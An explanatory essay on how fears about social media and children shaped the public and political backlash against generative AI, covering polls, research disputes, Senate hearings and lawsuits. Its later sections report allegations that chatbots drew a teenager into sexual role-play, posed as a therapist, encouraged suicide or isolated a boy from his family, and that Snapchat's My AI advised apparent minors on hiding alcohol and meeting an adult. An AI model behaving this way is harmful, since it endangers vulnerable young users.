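# The Public Backlash against Generative AI and Its Roots in Fears about Social Media and Children

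## How social media came to be seen as a danger to children

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a generative AI program that people converse with in ordinary language. A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend, partner or confidant. Generative AI runs in data centres, buildings full of computers that also train AI and run other online services.

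Public hostility to generative AI has grown since about 2023, and many of the politicians, campaigners and parents who voice it compare AI to social media. They say social media harmed a generation of children while governments failed to act, and that AI will do the same unless somebody steps in earlier. In a November 2025 survey of a random sample of American adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 59% said that more people getting their news from social media was bad for society, and 58% said the same of the growing use of AI in daily life. The similar percentages don't show that one opinion produced the other, but they are a reason to examine how social media got its bad reputation. Concern about children became part of that reputation fairly late.

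### Opinion of technology companies falls

Between 2015 and 2019, the share of Americans who said technology companies had a positive effect on the way things were going in the country fell from 71% to 50%, while the share who said the effect was negative rose from 17% to 33% (Pew Research Center, *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact*, 2019). The news agency UPI (2019) linked the fall to scandals such as the one involving Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The link is plausible, but it is based on the scandals and the fall happening at around the same time.

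Opinion after this point is harder to trace because the figures come from two survey series. In the older one, people could volunteer that technology companies' effect was mixed, and nearly a fifth did so or gave no opinion. Pew's online panel leaves little room for that answer. In 2019, the panel found 58% of both Republicans and Democrats positive about technology companies, compared with 44% and 54% in the older series. The older series' 71% therefore can't be compared directly with the panel's later figures. Opinion still declined within the panel. Pew Research Center's *Anti-corporate sentiment in U.S. is now widespread in both parties* (2022) showed that by October 2022 the country was split, with 49% positive and 47% negative. The whole decline was among Republicans, whose positive share fell to 40% while Democrats' stayed the same. By January 2024, opinion had recovered a little,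 to 53% positive and 44% negative (Pew Research Center, 2024).

Republicans' views of other businesses also worsened in the same years. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of Republicans who rated banks positively fell from 63% to 38%, and the share who rated large corporations positively fell from 54% to 26%. Some of the apparent disillusion with technology was probably disillusion with big companies in general.

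Americans viewed social media more negatively than the technology industry as a whole. In July 2020, 64% thought it had a mostly negative effect on the country and 10% a mostly positive one, Pew reported in *64% of Americans say social media have a mostly negative effect* (2020). Among those who thought the effect was negative, 28% gave misinformation as their main reason and 16% gave hate, harassment and extremism. The next most common reason was that users believe whatever they read, and others cited censorship or partisanship. Harm to children was not among the reasons Pew listed. When Pew repeated the question in February 2024 for *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (2024), the totals were still 64% and 10%, but the gap between the parties had narrowed. The negative share fell from 78% to 71% among Republicans and rose from 53% to 59% among Democrats. Most Americans therefore already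 viewed social media negatively before the argument about children reached its height, and that argument did not visibly enlarge the majority.

### The worry settles on children

In the autumn of 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, made public thousands of pages of the company's internal reports and emails, which the *Wall Street Journal* published as "The Facebook Files". Facebook's researchers had been asking teenagers about Instagram, which the company also owned. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), a chapter of the annual World Happiness Report, collects the most damaging findings. In a study across six countries, one in three teenage girls said Instagram had made them more unhappy with their bodies, while 22% said it had made them feel better about their looks. Teenagers also blamed the app, unprompted, for anxiety and depression. Another former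 insider, Arturo Béjar, later disclosed a survey in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances within the past week.

These surveys recorded what young people believed or remembered, so they could not establish how Instagram affected anyone's mental health. They still changed the political debate, because the company had known about the complaints and had not made them public.

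In 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, issued an advisory on social media and youth mental health. He cited research that linked heavy use to double the later risk of depression, and he warned of a "profound risk" to the young. The Los Angeles Times reported his position in *Science doesn't yet support broad restrictions on teens' access to social media* (2023) as being that nobody had enough evidence to call social media safe for them. This position reverses the usual burden of proof, since it requires a company to show that its product is harmless instead of requiring critics to prove harm.

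In 2024 Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University who has since extended his warnings to AI, published *The Anxious Generation*. In Haidt's account, smartphones made social media available at every hour in the early 2010s, and teenagers moved their social lives onto it during puberty, when the brain is unusually open to change. Rates of depression, anxiety and self-harm began to climb soon afterwards in many Western countries, and he argues that the move online was a large part of the cause.

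Many parents were already wary of social media. In a Harris Poll of 1,013 American parents, which Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch helped run, 62% wished TikTok had never been invented. The same share said this about guns, and 9% said it about bicycles.

### The case against social media

The 2026 chapter is the fullest statement of the case, and Haidt and Rausch say openly that they are writing as prosecutors. They separate two questions that people often treat as one: whether ordinary use today puts a child at substantially higher risk (product safety), and whether social media helped cause the rise in mental illness during the 2010s (historical trends). They answer yes to both, with more confidence on the first. They also ask the reader to judge as a civil jury would, by what is more likely than not. They reason that if social media is safe, an age limit only makes children wait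 a few years to use it, but if it is dangerous, inaction does them far more harm.

They offer seven lines of evidence, three of which are testimony from young people, from the adults around them, and from inside the companies. Among Americans aged 18 to 27, 47% wished TikTok had never been created, compared with 15% for YouTube. When Leonardo Bursztyn and fellow economists asked college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for a month, the average was $59. But if most others on campus gave it up too, the students would on average have paid to be rid of it. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence that people are glad the product exists. Meta, Facebook's parent company, surveyed more than 1,000 clinicians, and 78% said that social media worsens depressive disorders in their patients. Lawsuits have brought out evidence from inside the companies, including a TikTok executive's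 remark that the product "has baked into it compulsive use" and Snap's count of some 10,000 user reports a month of sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. Testimony is good evidence of direct harms such as blackmail, because victims know it happened to them, but it is weaker evidence on depression, where people must guess at the cause.

The other four lines are academic research, and here the dispute begins.

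In the simplest studies, researchers ask many young people once about their hours online and their state of mind. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent under one. Yet a review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall wellbeing, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Haidt and Rausch object that "wellbeing" in that review combines many unlike things. The review's correlation was 0.13 for depression alone and 0.18 for anxiety. A correlation of 0.13 means that under 2% of the differences in depression between people go along with differences in social media use (the share is the correlation squared). Both camps can be right about the numbers, since those who call the link trivial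 cite this 2% and their opponents cite the doubled risk among the heaviest users.

Neither number shows whether social media causes depression. A depressed 14-year-old girl who spends five hours a day on TikTok, for example, may have become depressed because of the app. She may instead have been depressed first and turned to her phone because she couldn't face her friends, which researchers call reverse causation. Or bullying at school may have caused both the depression and the heavy use. These three cases look identical in a single survey. The hours are doubtful too, because most studies rely on teenagers' own estimates. Random errors in those estimates make a real link look weaker. If unhappy teenagers overestimate their use more than happy ones do, the errors can make a link appear where none exists.

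Studies that follow the same children over time can help show whether heavy social media use or distress came first. In one study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression. Candice Odgers, a psychologist and Haidt's most prominent critic, wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that where studies find a link over time, it is that troubled young people go on to use the platforms more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch answer that the three studies she cited do not support her claim, because one did not measure time on social media, a second combined it with other screen use, and the third found effects in both directions among girls. They also acknowledge a study by Qiqi Cheng and colleagues, published while their chapter was in final editing, in which social media use did not predict later symptoms in boys or girls. Even a consistent link over time would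 leave doubt about the cause, since something else, such as a family quarrel, can lead a child first to use social media more and later to become depressed.

Researchers usually address this problem with experiments, which randomly assign some people to cut down on social media. One pooled analysis of 32 trials, with 5,544 participants, found that restricting social media improved depression by 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary) and anxiety by 0.28. Christopher Ferguson had earlier pooled 27 studies and found an effect of 0.088, with a margin of error that included zero. When other researchers split Ferguson's studies by length, they found that breaks of under a week made people feel slightly worse and longer ones slightly better. Haidt and Rausch attribute this difference to withdrawal. In a trial Meta ran in 2020, users who left Facebook for a week reported less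 depression, anxiety and loneliness. The company dropped the project and dismissed the result as "tainted" by the prevailing story about social media. Dismissing the result suited Meta, but the concern is a fair one for every trial of this kind, since participants know that they have given something up and have heard that they should feel better for it. Many of the participants were also young adults rather than children.

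The last line of evidence comes from natural experiments, where something other than a researcher decides who gets access first. Economists found that mental health worsened after fast internet arrived in parts of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, most of all among young women and girls. Because fast internet brings much more than social media, Facebook's spread across American campuses between 2004 and 2006 may be better evidence. Symptoms of mental illness rose after it arrived. Haidt and Rausch found one study with the opposite result, on American broadband from 2000 to 2008, which attributed the improvement in mental health mostly to a better local economy.

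Haidt and Rausch use a calculation to connect these modest effects to a national crisis. On a common wellbeing scale, the average score is about 51, the standard deviation is 7, and a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly 7.7% of people fall below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 of a standard deviation, the average gain in wellbeing from the trials, about 5% would. A rise of about 1.5 points per person would therefore remove about a third of the cases. The calculation is correct and shows why a small effect may deserve attention. But it assumes that the gain is real, lasting, and much the same for everyone, which short trials on volunteers can't establish.

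### The National Academies' answer

A committee of 11 experts had reviewed much of the same research for the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government and public. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), first released in December 2023, stated that the committee's review "did not support the conclusion" that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. Most of the studies were single surveys that found small effects. But the committee also described harm through lost sleep, distraction and unhealthy comparison with others, and one member, Douglas Gentile, said in a statement on Newswise that there were "valid reasons to be concerned".

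But the committee also found benefits for teenagers who are seriously ill or bereaved, or who are gay or transgender and have little support at home. The members wrote that restrictions would be justified if the overall experience ranged only from harmful to neutral. Because it did not, they judged broad restrictions neither practical nor desirable, and asked for industry design standards and media education. This directly challenges the claim that children lose little by staying off social media, although the committee wrote before Haidt's book and the 2026 chapter appeared.

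Haidt and Rausch reply that the committee answered only the historical question. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, quoted the committee's conclusion to the US Senate in 2024, and Haidt and Rausch accuse social media executives of using doubt about past trends to deflect questions about whether the product is safe now. Their logic is right, because one can be unsure what happened to a whole population after 2012 and still be sure that a product injures some of its users. The committee's chapter on health lists such injuries. The remaining disagreement is about how large the indirect harm is and what children would lose.

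Nearly every American teenager has a smartphone, so researchers have hardly anyone to compare the users with. The committee illustrated the problem with an example from epidemiology. If everybody in a population smoked, smoking could explain hardly any of the difference between those who got lung cancer and those who did not. The committee treated this as a reason for caution, while Haidt and Rausch suspect that it leads studies to understate the damage. When a whole class moves its friendships onto an app, a child without an account loses company too, and comparing that child with a heavy user will miss this harm. Further surveys within one generation are unlikely to settle which interpretation is right.

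### Orben's cycle of technology panics

The psychologist Amy Orben thinks there is a reason why research on new technologies lags behind their spread, and that this has happened before. She is part of the dispute herself, because Haidt and Rausch criticise analyses including one she published with Andrew Przybylski in 2019 for making the link look too small to matter. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) opens with the paediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of American children in 1941. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared them with alcoholics. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. Parents complained that they could not keep radio out of the house, much as parents now complain about phones.

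Orben defines a "technology panic" as a period when the general public worries intensely about a particular technology, and she divides it into four stages.

Public concern about a new technology starts when it takes up a visible share of children's free time. People tend to assume that technology drives social change and that they can do little to steer it, so they connect the new technology with whatever already worries them about the young. In the 1950s that worry was delinquency, which the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed on comic books.

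Politicians take up the panic next. It lets them appear to defend children against an industry, which is easier than dealing with poverty or poor schools. Senator Estes Kefauver, for example, made his name partly by investigating comics. Politicians then ask scientists for answers and give them money and attention.

In the third stage, scientists start from scratch because they have no shared theory for applying lessons from the last technology. They first ask whether the new technology as a whole harms children as a group. They take years to reach better questions about which children are affected, which content matters, and in which direction the influence runs. Film researchers were already asking about age, sex and past experience by 1933, but researchers on radio, television and video games each started over.

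In the last stage, the research is still too slow and its findings too contradictory to guide policy. The panic usually goes unresolved because people start worrying about a newer technology and largely forget the earlier research. The cycle is named after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever and see it roll back down.

Orben wrote before ChatGPT existed, so the reaction to generative AI is a fair test of her account. She implies that the next popular technology will face the same charges of addiction and isolation, with the same lack of evidence, and that worry about social media will fade as the new technology takes its place. The second prediction looks doubtful so far. Most Americans still disapproved of social media as a source of news in November 2025, and courts and governments acted against the platforms more forcefully in 2025 and 2026 than before,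 while alarm about AI was growing. Worry about social media may still fade slowly, since Orben notes that scholars disagree about how fast old worries die.

A cycle of past panics also cannot show that the present worry is mistaken. Haidt and Rausch argue that this worry differs from the scare over comics because today's parents describe changes in their own children, and young people themselves complain. The first reason is weak, because parents in the 1930s also described what they saw in their own homes. The second is stronger, because it is hard to find a generation of young adults who wished that comics had never existed.

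Orben is sceptical of the case against social media, but she expects a truly dangerous technology to come along sooner or later. She draws on the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harms are plain, society has built itself around it and control has become slow and expensive. She therefore recommends making provisional rules before the evidence is complete, then monitoring and correcting them. Her programme is more tentative than that of Haidt, social media's chief critic, who wants a minimum age of 16 for accounts, but their advice on when to act is much the same.

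## The social media comparison enters AI politics, 2022–2024

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin were well known as critics of social media when ChatGPT appeared. They had founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, and helped make *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about the harms of social media. Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that people inside AI companies called them both in January 2023 for help in raising the alarm about a race between the companies. In another interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris said that he and Raskin then interviewed about 100 leading people in the field and turned what they heard into a talk.

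Harris and Raskin gave the talk, "The AI Dilemma", on 9 March 2023, and The Singju Post has published a transcript. They described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, because every time someone swipes on TikTok, a computer predicts which video will keep that person scrolling. They called this "curation AI". The engineers only wanted to maximise engagement, meaning the time and attention users give a product, and nobody intended the addiction, polarisation and fake news that the two men blame on it. But every company had to compete for attention or lose to the others, and in Harris's words "humanity lost". The two men called generative AI, or "creation AI", the second contact and said that another race had begun.

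They also argued that nobody had repaired social media because, by the time the harms were plain, journalism, elections and teenagers' friendships all depended on the platforms. Harris said of AI that "we want to get to it before it becomes entangled in our society". The two men set aside the fear that machines will outgrow human control, though they called it a real concern. The comparison with social media let them point to a danger that listeners already knew from their own phones.

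Others may have drawn the parallel earlier, but Harris and Raskin fully developed it and presented it on television that spring. In an interview with the broadcaster Lester Holt, *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, Harris said that companies could not release AI so fast and also get it right.

### Haidt and Schmidt's four threats

Jonathan Haidt joined the argument two months later with an unlikely partner, Eric Schmidt, who had run Google and admitted to having been naive about what would follow from connecting everybody. Haidt and Schmidt (2023), in *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic*, an essay for The Atlantic, described four threats:

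1. AI would flood public conversation with fabricated material, until people hesitated to trust anything.
2. Companies, criminals and foreign governments would use artificial personalities, tailored to each user, to manipulate people.
3. Social media would become more addictive for children, and chatbots would offer them artificial friends who asked nothing of them.
4. Authoritarian governments would become better at tracking their citizens and spreading propaganda.

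They proposed five reforms. Platforms should verify who is behind each account and label bots. Governments or platforms should require marks on AI-generated images and sound. Platforms should open their data to users, officials and researchers. Platforms should also sometimes be liable for what they choose to promote. The age at which a child can use the internet as an adult should rise from 13 to 16 and be effectively enforced.

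Of the five proposals, only the marking of AI-generated material is mainly a rule for AI. The other four are rules for social media, and campaigners could have proposed most of them before ChatGPT existed. Haidt and Schmidt mainly predicted that AI would make social media worse, a narrower claim than Harris and Raskin's. But Haidt also made the broader claim in his own summary of the essay, *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*. He called social media's unregulated spread a disaster, said that generative AI was spreading faster, and wrote, "Let's not make the same mistake again."

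### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Eleven days after the essay appeared, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, began by playing a fake recording of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

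His colleagues repeated the point. Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, recalled that the government had deliberately left online platforms alone when the industry was young. "I don't want to repeat that mistake again," he said. The Democrat Chris Coons expected the consequences of AI, good and bad, to exceed those of social media by orders of magnitude. The Republican Lindsey Graham wanted to "learn from the mistakes we made with social media". He described a mother who complained to a company three times about the bullying of her child, got no answer, and could not sue after the child's suicide. Marcus agreed: "We acted too slowly with social media." Courthouse News opened its report of the hearing with this theme.

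Altman resisted the comparison. When Amy Klobuchar asked about election misinformation, he said that "this is not social media" and called ChatGPT a "single-player experience", in which one person uses a tool and can check or change what it produces. The distinction suited his company, but he was not using it to avoid regulation, since he asked the same senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems.

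Blumenthal kept using the comparison. At a Judiciary Committee hearing in July 2023, he said the mistake on social media had been "to delay and disregard the danger", according to a press release from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. The hearing was the committee's fifth on AI that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). In September, his office said he hoped to present legislation by the end of the year. A year later he was still taking testimony (Hendrix, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*, 2024), which left Congress open to the same criticism of slowness on AI as on social media.

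### The comparison as an argument

Speakers at these events rarely set out their reasoning in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. Social media did serious harm.
2. Earlier rules would have prevented much of that harm.
3. AI resembles social media in the ways that made social media harmful.
4. Therefore governments should make rules for AI early.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow unless the harm that early rules prevent also outweighs their drawbacks, and most of the dispute with the other side is about whether it does.

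The evidence that social media did serious harm is stronger for some harms than for others. Durbin spoke of child exploitation, bullying and drug sales. In their chapter of the World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch say they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents suffer direct harms like these every year. Researchers still disagree about whether social media caused the rise in teenage depression. Harris and Raskin's claim that it broke down democracy is even harder to establish. Haidt and Schmidt cite a review in which most reported links between digital media use and political trust looked bad for democracy, but these links don't establish cause. Even without the larger claims, the direct harms are bad enough to justify some rules.

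The claim about earlier rules is weaker, partly because Congress did make rules early. In 1996 it passed Section 230, which protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Two years later it passed a law on children's privacy. According to Haidt and Schmidt, the first draft required a parent's consent before companies could collect data from anyone under 16, but lobbyists for online shops, together with civil liberties groups, got the age lowered to 13. Congress also made companies liable only if they had "actual knowledge" that a user was younger, so a child who claims to be 13 can open an account. Both laws are older than Facebook, but they were lenient and stayed that way for decades.

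Stricter early rules might have prevented a good deal of direct harm. An enforceable age limit of 16 would probably have kept many 11-year-olds off Instagram, and a company that parents could sue would have had more reason to answer Graham's mother. But nobody in 1998 could have written sensible rules for TikTok's feed, which did not exist. Even in 2023, people who agreed about the harm disagreed about the right rules. Ravi Iyer, a former Facebook employee whom Haidt had consulted, accepted the essay's diagnosis but argued in *Why Haidt and Schmidt's Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient* that its remedies had limits it had missed. Harris and Raskin thought that treating addiction, disinformation and mental health one at a time would fail while companies still competed for attention. The premise that early rules would have done more than reduce direct harm is therefore mostly a guess.

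### How far AI resembles social media

Generative AI had some plain similarities to social media. By the spring of 2023, Snapchat had a chatbot called My AI, designed to behave as a friend, and Meta was planning chatbots for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Stewart and Tanner (2026), in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI*, observe that most of the companies building AI are technology companies Americans already knew, with OpenAI and Anthropic as newcomers. A Canadian parliamentary witness, in testimony on openparliament.ca, thought the companies were also behaving as they had with social media, developing the technology faster than governments could react and then lobbying to slow governments down.

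Children were also using the new products. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that ChatGPT was for adults, or for children 13 and over with a parent's permission, and acknowledged that people get around such limits all the time. When a journalist and a researcher posed as underage teenagers, Snapchat's My AI advised them on hiding the smell of alcohol and on planning a first sexual encounter with a 31-year-old man.

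In 2023, OpenAI's business model seemed to set it apart from social media companies. Ossoff warned Altman that companies whose revenue depends on how much people use their products design them to hold everyone's attention, including children's. Altman replied that OpenAI sold subscriptions, not advertising, and was so short of computer chips that it would rather people used ChatGPT less. A chip shortage is a poor long-term safeguard, and when Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertisements, Altman said, "I wouldn't say never." In February 2026, Stewart and Tanner report, OpenAI announced a trial of labelled advertisements beneath ChatGPT's answers. Subscriptions also give a company a reason to keep customers coming back, but less reason than advertising to prolong their use, because subscribers pay the same fee however long they use the product.

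Other differences between chatbots and social media have held up better. A conversation with a chatbot is private. On Instagram, a 14-year-old girl compares herself with her classmates and may hear from adult strangers. A chatbot by itself exposes her to neither, so much of the argument about bullying and predators does not apply. She also doesn't lose her friends by avoiding chatbots, as she might by leaving TikTok. But privacy also means that no friend or parent sees when a conversation goes wrong.

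The case for holding the company responsible is also stronger for AI than for social media in one respect, because a chatbot company produces the words itself. Marcus told the senators there was a "fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content". Meta can blame a stranger who posts something cruel on Facebook, but if ChatGPT produces something cruel, OpenAI's own system wrote it, even if a user asked for it. Altman told Graham that Section 230 was not the right framework for his product.

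AI therefore resembles social media most in who sells it, who uses it and what the sellers want, and much less in how it could hurt someone. That makes the comparison more useful for deciding when to act than for choosing rules. For instance, verifying every account might deter a blackmailer on Instagram, but it would do little for a lonely teenager whose chatbot agrees with everything she says.

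### The opposite lesson

Some people conclude from the same history that government restraint worked. In their view, strict rules in the 1990s would have kept useful services from appearing, a loss greater than the harm avoided. Graham, who wanted companies to face lawsuits, said that Congress had limited such suits so that the internet could flourish. Durbin noted that many senators had built careers on the belief that the economy thrives when government gets out of the way.

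John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to suppose that many members of Congress did not understand AI but might eagerly regulate it in ways that damaged it. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman said that American companies might fall behind China's and that small firms might struggle with burdens OpenAI could easily bear. Marcus added that large companies might capture the regulator and use it to shut out rivals. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, thought industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, so he wanted to hold companies accountable by letting injured people sue them instead.

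Fear can also produce bad rules. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* cautioned that low trust might lead politicians to pass hasty restrictions or bans. A column in The Manila Times (2026) offered other technologies as precedents. Germany closed its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The share of Americans who thought genetically modified food was safe fell to 27% by 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe. People who compare AI with genetically modified food will worry about needless restriction, while those who compare it with Instagram will worry about acting too late.

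Nobody can observe the services or the injuries that strict rules would have prevented, so neither side can measure its main claim. The objection that strict rules block useful services is strongest against licensing, where a mistake could hold back a whole technology. It is weaker against a narrow rule, such as requiring companies to test a chatbot before offering it to children, because little is lost if the rule turns out to be unnecessary.

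### What the public thought

Pew asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results:

| Survey | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
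| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |

The first survey isn't perfectly comparable, because Pew Research Center (2026) used a longer question in 2021 that described AI as programs designed to learn human tasks. Even so, concern was ahead of excitement by two to one a year before ChatGPT existed. Concern then rose by 14 points in eight months, which Pew's Alec Tyson described to TechNewsWorld as "a notable shift in public opinion". MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) reported a similar shift, with 39% of American adults believing AI was safe and secure in July 2023, nine points fewer than in November 2022.

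Harris and Raskin's talk, the *Atlantic* essay, the Senate hearing and ChatGPT's rise to an estimated 100 million users all fell within those eight months. Pew's question doesn't show which of these changed people's minds. Fear of losing jobs is at least as plausible a cause as memories of Facebook, because McClain and Park note that job loss was already among the main reasons for concern in 2021.

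The age pattern also fits poorly with the idea that experience with social media produced the concern about AI. In 2024, 59% of Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 39% of those under 30, who had grown up with social media. Older people may have been worried for their grandchildren, but the generation supposedly harmed by social media was still the least wary of AI. The share of this group that was more concerned than excited passed 50% only in 2026.

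### The forecast of a shorter honeymoon

In June 2023, the political scientists Kates, Ladd and Tucker asked in *How Americans' confidence in technology firms has dropped* whether AI companies would lose the public's goodwill faster than earlier technology companies had. They used the American Institutional Confidence poll, which surveyed 5,400 people in 2018 and 4,070 in 2021, including 2,370 from the first round. Average confidence in Facebook, Amazon and Google fell by 13% to 18%, more than for any other institution included in both surveys. Among people interviewed twice, the youngest fifth lost confidence fastest.

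Their analysis, published by Brookings, a Washington research institute, also found that occasional and heavy social media users were more likely to report improved confidence in technology companies, after accounting for age, party and earlier confidence. This fits badly with the idea that people turned against the companies by using their products. People who expected technology to make life worse reported less confidence.

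They drew a "cautionary tale" for ChatGPT from the overall fall. They wrote that new technologies enjoy a honeymoon with the public, and that it was "worth asking" whether ChatGPT's would end sooner. Stewart and Tanner later described this as a warning that honeymoons were likely to shrink, which is a stronger claim than the original.

The forecast was half right. Most Americans still thought well of technology companies in 2015, eleven years after Facebook's launch. AI never had nearly as much goodwill in Pew's surveys, where only a small minority were excited about it from the start. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. These polls are an imperfect test of the forecast because they covered AI in general, while Kates and his colleagues had asked about particular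 companies. But they suggest that most Americans were wary of AI from the beginning, warmed to it a little as they got used to it, and then cooled again.

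## Chatbots are blamed for harm to teenagers, 2024–2026

Until the autumn of 2024, warnings that chatbots would repeat the harms of social media were mostly predictions. Critics could cite tests in which adults posed as teenagers, but no well-known case of parents blaming a chatbot for their child's death. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI. Her eldest son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14.

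### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI users talk with invented characters, and Sewell grew attached to one modelled on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia later alleged to the Senate, in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), that chatbots on the service drew her son into sexual conversations and presented themselves as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist. When he wrote about suicide, the service did not alert an adult, and shortly before his death a chatbot urged him to "come home" to it. Character Technologies replied that it cared deeply about users' safety, and it announced new protections on the day she sued.

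Legal Newsline reported that Garcia's lawyers included the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that was already suing social media companies over injuries to young people. Like those suits, hers was a product-design claim, which blames an injury on how a company designed its product and not on what users posted. Lawyers use such claims against social media companies to get around Section 230. That law gives little protection to a chatbot company, whose own software writes the words, so Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

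Character.AI's lawyers compared its chatbots to the computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). American courts have mostly refused to hold the makers of games, films and records liable for what their audiences later did. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway nevertheless let most of the case proceed, including claims against Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech".

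Her ruling was more limited than this may suggest. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025) reported that she rejected the free-speech defence "at least for now". She also let the company argue on behalf of its users, who in her view have a right to receive what the chatbots produce. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, complained that her analysis was cursory. The objection has some force, because a reader's right to a text doesn't obviously depend on who or what wrote it. But a film is the same for everyone who sees it, while Character.AI's software wrote each reply to Sewell in response to what he had just typed.

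No higher court ruled on the question. Character Technologies and Google settled with Garcia and other families in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, describes the suits as accusing the platform of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide, but no jury weighed those accusations.

### Raine v. OpenAI

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the suit was the first of its kind against the company and alleged that ChatGPT had isolated Adam from his family and become his suicide coach. Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that the family's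 lawyers promised to prove OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market for the sake of billions of dollars.

OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool, not a companion. The Center for Humane Technology, which Harris and Raskin founded, argued in its *Litigation Case Study* that the Raine case therefore revealed problems with chatbots in general. That is reasonable as a point about design, since many companies train chatbots to be agreeable and to sustain long conversations, but one family's case isn't enough to establish how often such conversations go badly.

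In court in November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). According to the company, he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Claims Journal (2025) reported.

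Both sides may be right about the transcripts. In their complaint, the Raines counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as Adam made, but some of these may be referrals to help that OpenAI cites in its defence. A chatbot can also recommend a helpline in one message and encourage despair in another. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the family had quoted the transcripts selectively and that the company had given the court the full versions under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. Meanwhile, OpenAI had added controls that let parents limit a teenager's use and receive alerts about signs of distress.

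Seven more suits followed in November 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and delusions even when they had no history of mental illness (Fortune, 2025). At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the existing cases, including Raine, to proceed together. There were 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and 12 according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). There were about two dozen by July, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026), and 33 by December. These numbers are a poor measure of harm to teenagers, because many plaintiffs are adults or their relatives, and publicity brings lawyers new clients.

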